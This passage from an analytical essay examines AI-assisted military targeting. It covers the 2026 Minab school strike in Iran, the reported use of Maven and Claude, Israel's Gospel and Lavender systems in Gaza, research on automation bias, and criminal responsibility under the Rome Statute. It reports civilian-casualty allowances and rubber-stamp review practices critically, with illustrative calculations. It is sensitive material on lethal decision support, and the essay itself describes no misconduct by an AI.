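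The images that planners used were reportedly seven years old, but they would have been taken after the fence went up and the play area appeared, at about the time the analyst spotted the change. Their age therefore can't fully explain the mistake. Someone also needed to check them to see whether the building was still military.

The no-strike list, which is supposed to include schools, was a separate chance to catch the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the centre's work on updating it. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) reports losing about two-thirds of its roughly 40 staff in 2025. After wider cuts to civilian-protection work, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department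 "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy required by federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The cuts may have removed a chance to find the error, but they did not cause it, because the entry had already been wrong for about nine years when they began.

### An ageing database and ignored warnings

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its information by hand. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

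In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had known the Iranian data was old. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese-language summary by the news agency Xinhua, gives the details. Both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for those that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were still out of date when the war began.

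According to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources told CNN that commanders had received messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that staff developed targets on a platform with built-in alerts.

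If these anonymous accounts are right, lack of time is a poor excuse. It made sense to update the data on mobile launchers first, because they move and can fire on US troops. But a building stays where it is, so commanders could have left it off the first day's list until someone had checked a recent image. CNN found one from December 2025 that shows people apparently playing in the school yard. The United States had also been preparing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades and, with Israel, chose the day the war began.

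### A correct calculation from a wrong entry

A program that assessed proportionality without a single error could still have approved this strike. Suppose it followed the US procedure for estimating civilian harm, using a database that listed the school as part of the base:

1. The program takes the target's identity from the database. The entry describes a military building, so the target passes.
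2. It draws an outline around the target and searches the surrounding area for civilian buildings. The school is inside the outline, so the search does not find it.
3. It estimates casualties in any civilian buildings nearby. It adds nothing for the target, because the entry gives no reason to expect civilians there.
4. It compares the total with the military advantage. If nobody else is within range, the program weighs zero deaths against some advantage and finds the strike proportionate.

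A stricter limit on civilian deaths would not have helped, because an officer who would accept thirty and one who would accept none would both approve a strike expected to kill no civilians. Arkin's ethical governor could not have stopped the attack either, because a rule against bombing schools has no effect if the building isn't labeled as a school in the program's data.

If the entry had been correct, the proportionality question would not have come up for this building, because a school with no military use is a civilian object and no military advantage can justify aiming at it. The failure therefore came earlier, at verification. Just Security accepts that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have satisfied the proportionality rule "on its face". But it finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible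 to verify a target, given that the building was stationary and unclassified satellite images showed its new use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* also concluded in March that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions.

The correct entry would also have mattered for strikes on the real base next door. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Suppose the whole school had been in the outer half of a weapon's collateral effects radius, where the US method assumes that a quarter of the people would be hurt:

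170 × 0.25 = 42.5 and 264 × 0.25 = 66

If somebody had recorded that the building was a school, the program would have needed only a simple calculation to predict between 43 and 66 casualties among the pupils during school hours and none at night. Planners could then have waited until the evening.

Adding more reviewers does little good if they all rely on the same database entry. Just Security points out that a military lawyer working from the DIA's label would not have found the mistake. If four reviewers each had an even chance of spotting it from separate evidence, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen, but if they all relied on the database, they would miss it every time. An officer who checks a program's recommendation against the database the program used would miss it too.

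### The Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

According to the Washington Post, Palantir's Maven Smart System, the strike-planning software that grew out of Project Maven, suggested targets during planning for the Iran campaign, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its AI tools also helped evaluate strikes afterwards.

Published accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within the system. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times reports that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

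US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Staff also have to check that each building still matches its description in the database. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compare one target with recent images and other sources. Checking 460 targets a day would take 920 hours, or 115 analysts working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. If software speeds up the search for targets but not this check, the army will have to skip some checks unless it adds analysts, carries out fewer strikes or starts checking earlier.

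### Whether AI caused, spread or could have caught the error

Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The dates support their account of the error's origin, since the building's military label dates from before the school separated from the base and Project Maven began only in 2017.

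But evidence that people made the entry does not establish what software did with it in 2026. Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan, giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence", if the system took in old DIA codes without checking them. A commander looking at a ranked list with exact coordinates might not notice that one label was ten years out of date. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge was feeding a model current and accurate data.

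This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that it happened. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* goes further, stating that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised properly. The New York Times account of the preliminary inquiry mentions no such finding, and the Arms Control Association itself calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

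Other experts think more software could have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some of the specialists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times want software to compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to review.

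Their case is strong for an error like this one. The school was publicly listed, and a US analyst had already noticed the change. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database might have been enough to catch the error, without any AI. An automatic comparison would also produce false alarms, but probably a manageable number. Suppose 100 entries out of 10,000 describe buildings that are now civilian, and the software flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the other 9,900. Analysts would have 585 flags to check, including the 90 real errors. At half an hour each, the checks would take about 290 hours, which a team of 40 could finish in a day.

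The main reason to doubt that new alerts would help is CNN's report that commanders bypassed the existing warnings. But those warnings seem to have covered Iranian targets in general, without identifying which entries were wrong. A message that public maps show a school at the target's coordinates would be harder to dismiss. It would be more reliable still if the software kept the target off the strike list until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed. The software should not delete the target automatically, though, because an enemy could then protect a base by labelling it as a school on a public map.

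These explanations can all be partly right. People left the wrong label in place and reportedly ignored warnings, the pace of the campaign left less time for checks, and better-connected software might have exposed the mistake. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven suggested or ranked the school, whether it used the DIA's label, or whether Claude processed any document about the site. It is also unclear who approved the target and whether Israeli intelligence was involved.

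It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd in the last day or two before a strike can also ask for software to compare old and new images, but it is not known whether anyone did so for Minab.

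### The unpublished investigation

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen's July report for CNN, says that within a week of the strike the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March. The New York Times published the preliminary findings about outdated data on 11 March. The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a report to Centcom in April.

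Centcom then kept the report. It had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced this stage, and that examining failures going back years had caused the delay. CNN's other sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time. One suggested that the Pentagon feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.

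According to CNN's sources, Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. That information could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid the same mistake.

In their July letter, the senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation. Kaine separately asked why the school had stayed on the list after the analyst's warning, and requested answers by 14 August. Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although the report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released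 it since.

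## Whether people who approve machine output still judge

Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab school's entry several times and left it on the target list. Many proposals for using AI in targeting nevertheless rely on an officer to approve the targets that software recommends. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval protects civilians only if the officer can recognise a bad recommendation and has time to look for one.

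The most detailed accounts of officers approving machine output come from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They rely heavily on anonymous soldiers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject many of their claims.

### Gospel and Lavender

According to Sylvia (2025), the IDF's Gospel tool (Habsora in Hebrew) helps build files on fixed targets such as buildings, and its Lavender tool helps build files on people. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that "once the machine was activated" it generated 100 a day (Washington Post investigation, December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald).

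Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses a technique called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on people the army already regards as militants and on a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed. The program identifies what the first group has in common and looks for others who resemble them. Being in a chat group with a suspected militant can raise a score, and so can changing phones often, which many people do in a war.

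People choose the score at which someone becomes a potential target. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, an officer known as B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. said the Lavender system marked 37,000 people at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers.

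### Twenty seconds or five hours

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, the only identity check left was whether the target was a man, which an officer could tell from a recorded voice. One source, B., spent about 20 seconds on each name and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

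That check could reveal that the program had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. B. said a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home.

The Washington Post's sources describe a wider range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours per recommendation, in the unit that produced targets, where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. One source said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

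The two investigations therefore agree that very brief checks happened, but not on how common they were. Accounts in +972 Magazine also differ on how long the practice lasted. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, but the reporter, Yuval Abraham, says in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that checking whether the target was a man was the only supervision for many months.

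Testing a sample was a reasonable way to estimate the list's accuracy, but it could not show which of the remaining names were wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be there by mistake. The figure would also no longer hold once officers lowered the threshold, because the added people would resemble known militants less closely. It also depended on what the checkers counted as a correct answer. One source said that the army had trained Lavender partly on data from employees of the Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants.

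### Civilian allowances by rank

The officers also described how many civilians they were allowed to kill along with a target. The New York Times reported on these limits in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, and Dawn and The Jerusalem Post repeated its main figures. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, gave the Washington Post a similar account. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, described the earlier practice.

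| Who gives the figure | Period | Civilian deaths permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tal Mimran | 2014 | 1 for a high-level militant |
| The New York Times | Earlier wars | Up to 5 on some occasions, rarely 10 |
| +972 Magazine | First weeks of the war | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some commanders |
| Breaking the Silence | War in Gaza | About 15 for a junior militant, far more for higher ranks |
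| The New York Times | From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in a strike ordered by a mid-ranking officer |

In the New York Times account, the figure of 20 limits what a mid-ranking officer may approve. That resembles a US casualty cut-off value, and the officer would still have to decide whether each strike within the limit was proportionate. +972 Magazine's sources describe a worse practice, in which the army applied the allowance to every suspected junior militant without weighing the advantage of killing that particular man. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," said one source, an officer in a target operation room. If they are right, the officers approving these strikes were comparing a casualty estimate with a number, which a program could have done equally well.

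B. said that the allowance for a single strike was 15 in the first week and then dropped to five, which made it hard to bomb a house while the whole family was at home, before his superiors raised it again. The New York Times found that the military had also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk.

Because Lavender's list contains errors, the allowance permits more civilian deaths per militant than it appears to. Suppose the army makes 100 strikes, each killing the marked man and 15 civilians, and ten of the marked men are not militants. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,510 civilians, or nearly 17 civilians for each militant. An officer who weighed 15 civilian deaths against one militant would not have accounted for the list's known error rate.

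### Estimating who had stayed

An allowance also depends on someone knowing how many people are in the building. B. said that at first officers "didn't really count people" because they could not tell who was at home.

One soldier told the Washington Post how his unit later estimated the risk to civilians for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided that number by the number of people believed to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The soldier was stunned by how simple this was. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Phoning residents to ask whether they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

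Counting phones can also understate how many people remain in a district. Suppose 4,000 people normally live there and the mast detects 1,000 phones, which gives an occupancy of 25 per cent and a green light. If only half of the people still there have a working phone, 2,000 remain and the true figure is 50 per cent. Even a correct district figure can mislead planners about a single house. If one family in four has stayed, a house for 12 people contains three on average. But families tend to leave together, so most houses are empty and some hold all 12. With an allowance of five, every house would pass, and a quarter of the strikes would kill 12 people.

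In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found related data in the source code of an Israeli military website about evacuations. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures consistent with a census from ten years earlier. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data, but pointed out that cutting off Gaza's electricity had made phones a poor guide to where people were. The New York Times likewise reported that the army relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians, according to Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

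### The IDF's denials

The IDF rejects most of this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. According to the IDF, commanders do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

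In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes several stages of approval. Gospel suggests a building for closer examination, an analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target and that its procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis". It also maintains that both tools make analysts' work more precise and reduce errors. According to Country News, the IDF told the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that it had consistently used lawful means and methods.

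Most of these denials concern the required procedures, while the soldiers describe what they did. Both could be true, since units may skip an independent examination that the army requires. The accounts conflict more directly on what Lavender does. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such system exists.

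Outsiders cannot settle this question. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution about drawing conclusions in The National (2024) because the IDF had not given independent access to its system. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. The fact that people set the allowances supports his view. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, also notes that nobody can fully check the claims without access, but concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF uses AI more for speed than for accuracy.

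Later disclosures have added little about the reviews. In 2025 +972 Magazine reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it does not show how many people died because an officer approved a bad recommendation. The IDF could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long analysts spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected.

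### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as one to bomb a man misidentified as a militant. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a family in a house the machine shows as empty, because the machine gave no warning.

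If a program is right more often than an officer, the officer may do better by following it, so deferring to a machine is not always a bias. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to Arkin's argument that software does not act out of anger. Deference becomes a problem when people keep following the machine despite having good reason to think it is wrong.

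*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, on how far people defer to a robot's advice. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone and saw a rapid series of pictures of targets marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the decision.

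The robot's advice was random. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers had told participants that the robot's abilities were limited and that it could be wrong. Even so, participants reversed their decision in most cases when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones. Making the robot look more human had little effect.

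These results show how easily advice can override a judgement someone has already made. But the participants were trying to remember an image they had seen for less than a second, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. An analyst with a file of intelligence has more reason to resist the advice, but may never form a first opinion, because the work begins with the program's recommendation.

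Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

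The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so an army cannot conclude from it that a short introduction to AI is worse than none. Its participants were also members of the public, and they were identifying aircraft, a task with a right answer, rather than deciding how many civilian deaths a target was worth.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by Adriana Salatino and colleagues, tested military cadets on the task closest to a proportionality judgement. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They did this without AI support, with an aggressive AI system and with a cautious one. The system's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

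The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, rose in the morally difficult cases. The two measures may capture different things, since a cadet can know that his own action caused the explosion and still think that part of the responsibility lies elsewhere. The reported drop is a concern if we rely on commanders' sense of responsibility to restrain the use of force. But cadets in a simulation risk nothing, and real officers who expect an investigation might feel differently.

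### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar without hurting anyone.

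The British defence ministry's board of inquiry into the Tornado case found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the equipment and codes that might have helped. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

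A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers expected, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. When real threats are that rare, even a system that seldom makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five.

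The Patriot case adds evidence that the experiments lack, because the crews were trained soldiers in a real war. It differs from the reported practice in Gaza because the crews thought a missile was about to hit them. An analyst checking whether a man at home belongs to Hamas usually faces no such danger and could take longer.

### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each recommendation depends on how many people review and how many recommendations they receive:

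minutes per recommendation = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ recommendations

Many of the 300 soldiers in the Israeli unit had other work, so suppose each spent four hours a day vetting targets, for a total of 1,200 hours a day. The table shows how long the unit would have needed to vet 37,000 names.

| Time per name | Total hours | Time for the whole unit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | Less than a fifth of a day |
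| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About a day and a half |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | About 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | About 154 days |

An army that wants to act on the whole list within a few days has only minutes to review each name. If it spends five hours on each file, it will need months, and many of the people will have moved by then.

On 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day since the war began, close to the US rate in Iran in 2026. The same 1,200 hours would allow more than two and a half hours for each target actually struck, so a shortage of reviewers does not by itself explain 20-second checks. If the sources are right, the hurry came mainly from the decision to treat tens of thousands of junior militants as targets and from commanders who kept demanding more targets.

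Software could also have created time for checking. A former Israeli officer told the Washington Post that image recognition had cut a week's work on satellite photographs to 30 minutes. An army could use the rest of that week to look for evidence that the site is civilian or to find more targets. Kohavi's figures suggest that the IDF chose to find more targets. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that works on US-Israeli military cooperation, defends that choice, arguing that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. Mimran, who wants Western armies to adopt AI, agrees that it is a "game-changer" for pace but doubts that it is one for quality.

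Reviewers' incentives matter as well as the time they have. If nine names in ten are correct, an officer who approves every name will be right 90 per cent of the time and will finish early. An officer who investigates each one will seem slow, and may never learn which of the rejected names were mistakes.

### Training, delay and second checks

Armies can train officers to recognize when to distrust the machine. In a 2000 study of simulated flying tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the Gaza examples, such training might help an officer reject a doubtful name but not notice a family that the software had failed to count. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions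 could not prevent it. Training with realistic false alarms still seems worthwhile, given how little of it the Patriot crew had received.

There is also some evidence that deliberate delay helps. The British board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied too heavily on AI advice less often when they were made to stop and think, for example by waiting for the advice or answering before they saw it. Participants liked these designs least, so officers under pressure might try to get round them. Holbrook's participants also answered first, but they usually gave way when the robot disagreed. A pause therefore helps most when the reviewer has other evidence to examine or when new information is likely to arrive,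 and would add little if the reviewer had only the same score to look at.

A second reviewer may add little protection. Skitka and colleagues found that pairs, whose members saw the same displays, missed problems and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. The IDF's earlier rule was a stronger safeguard than a second reviewer because it required two pieces of human intelligence, which could contradict the program. Analysts also had to confirm findings for the target bank with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target.

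It is hard for people to judge a finding independently if they do not know where it came from. Former Israeli officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish analysts' conclusions from those generated by algorithms. A commander could therefore take two reports as confirming each other when both rested on the same phone data. An internal audit had also found that some of the language software misunderstood Arabic slang. One source gave the example of *batikh*, or watermelon, which Hamas members used as a code word for a bomb. A reviewer who reads only the software's interpretation cannot tell whether the speaker meant the fruit or a bomb.

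An army can protect some civilians before anyone reviews a name. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets also covers which features a program relies on and how accurate it must be. An army could raise Lavender's threshold for flagging people or stop treating a change of phone as suspicious. The program would then miss more militants, but reviewers would receive fewer names, including fewer mistaken ones.

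An army can measure whether reviewers are still judging. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly add recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue, block anyone from acting on them, and count how many its officers reject. It could also compare officers' rejection rate for real recommendations with the program's error rate. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and officers reject only 1 per cent of all recommendations, they are approving at least nine in ten of the errors.

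## Who can be held responsible in law

Suppose an army is at war with a neighbouring state, whose forces have put a military radio relay on the roof of a block of flats. The power has been off for a week, and most of the residents' phones have run out of charge. A program counts the phones that are switched on and estimates that three civilians are inside. The officer reviewing the estimate misses the error and approves a strike, and the bomb kills 31 civilians.

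Assume everyone agrees that destroying the relay would have justified three deaths and that 31 were clearly excessive. Five parties contributed to the result, and each knew something different.

| Party | Part in the strike | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Approved it after two minutes | The estimate, and that the district had no power |
| Commander | Allowed strikes on relays with an estimate of up to five | That the estimates are sometimes far too low |
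| Developer, an engineer | Designed the phone count | That it fails where the power is off |
| Supplier, a company | Sold the program | The same, from test results it sent to the army's buyers |
| State | Bought and used the program | All of this, spread over several offices |

### The war crime of excessive attack

Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998) makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Prosecutors therefore must prove more than a breach of the proportionality rule, which covers any attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm.

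*ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* (Dahl, 2017), a lecture by a former judge advocate general of Norway, explains the added words "clearly" and "overall". "Clearly" requires an obvious excess, not just any excess, because the norm is imprecise and commanders need a considerable margin. "Overall" lets commanders count an attack's contribution to a larger operation, within limits. The Allies raided the coast of occupied Norway for several years, partly to make the Germans waste resources on fortifications, and Dahl considers that benefit too remote to count. In the invented case, the army could count what losing the relay would do to an enemy offensive, but not a vague contribution to winning the war.

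The article covers only international armed conflicts, and the statute's list of crimes for internal wars has no equivalent. Lawyers usually classify a war between governments and an armed group such as ISIS as non-international, so the article would not cover Hawija or al-Jadidah. Germany's code of international crimes also covers internal wars, but it requires that the attacker was certain the harm would occur. Prosecutors have rarely used the charge. In 2024 the International Criminal Court (ICC) included it in arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

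### The officer who approved the strike

The officer believed that three people would die and so did not know that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, which normally defeats the charge. The officer probably did not need to have formed that belief carefully, because under the statute a mistake of fact excludes guilt whenever it means the accused lacked the required knowledge. The officer would face a real risk of conviction after approving the strike despite live video showing thirty people in the stairwell.

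A harder case is an officer who suspects that dead phones might have made the count wrong but goes ahead with the attack. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined in the Katanga case to extend criminal liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it. Marta Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the first Additional Protocol is wider, because lawyers have read "wilfully" to include recklessness. That reading helps prosecutors mainly with the crime of attacking civilians, because for excessive attacks the Protocol also requires knowledge of the excessive harm.

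Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, also points out that neither treaty makes it a crime to breach the duty to take precautions. The officer who could have looked at the video and didn't may have broken IHL and may face discipline, but that failure is not itself a war crime.

Lowering the mental standard might not help much either. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports Bo's 2021 conclusion that even a standard based on accepting a risk could fail in most cases where people and machines work together. Software changes what its users perceive. Someone who sees only the number three on a screen may never consider that thirty people could be inside, in which case they cannot have accepted that risk.

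When states agreed the elements of the crime of launching a disproportionate attack, they added a requirement that the accused must have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who relies on a program's output of "proportionate" could claim to have made no judgement. A court could answer that someone who knows the expected harm and the expected advantage makes the judgement by approving the attack. That seems the better reading, because otherwise officers would be safer from prosecution the less they thought about the decision.

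If the officer were supervising an autonomous weapon, he or she might be accused of failing to stop it. War crimes provisions mostly describe actions, such as "launching" an attack. Bo explains that most national laws treat a failure to act as equivalent to an action if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. The person must also have been able to intervene, and an operator with two seconds to react may not have been.

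### The commander who set the limit

Suppose the commander had a report on 100 earlier strikes in which the program had estimated that three people were inside. The estimate was right in 90 of them, but in each of the other ten, there were 30 people inside.

average number of people = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7

The average is above the commander's limit of five, although every estimate was below it. Anyone who has read the report must treat the expected harm as higher than the program's figure and consider a one-in-ten chance of killing 30 people. Continuing to rely on the raw estimates could easily breach the proportionality rule or the duty to take precautions.

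It is less clear that the commander would be guilty of a war crime. He or she does not know that any particular strike will kill 30 people. But if the errors are independent, then over 44 strikes:

chance of at least one such error = 1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 99 per cent

Bo notes that practical or virtual certainty about a result counts as a form of intent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was practically certain of causing a massacre. The defence could reply that the statute refers to knowledge about "an attack", and that the commander was certain only about the series of attacks as a whole. The wording supports the defence, but its argument would protect someone who repeated the same risk until the disaster was almost inevitable.

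Command responsibility is a separate basis for holding the commander liable. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if forces under the commander's control commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. The "should have known" standard is lower than the knowledge required of the approving officer. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and if the approving officer honestly believed the estimate, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The program cannot count as the subordinate, as Alessandra Spadaro argued in the 2023 article "A Weapon Is No Subordinate".

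Command responsibility would apply if a commander ignored reports that officers were using the program's low occupancy estimates as a pretext for approving strikes on buildings they knew were full. To notice this pattern, a commander would need to know more than the program's average accuracy, including how far its estimates can fall short, in what conditions, and what officers do when other evidence contradicts an estimate.

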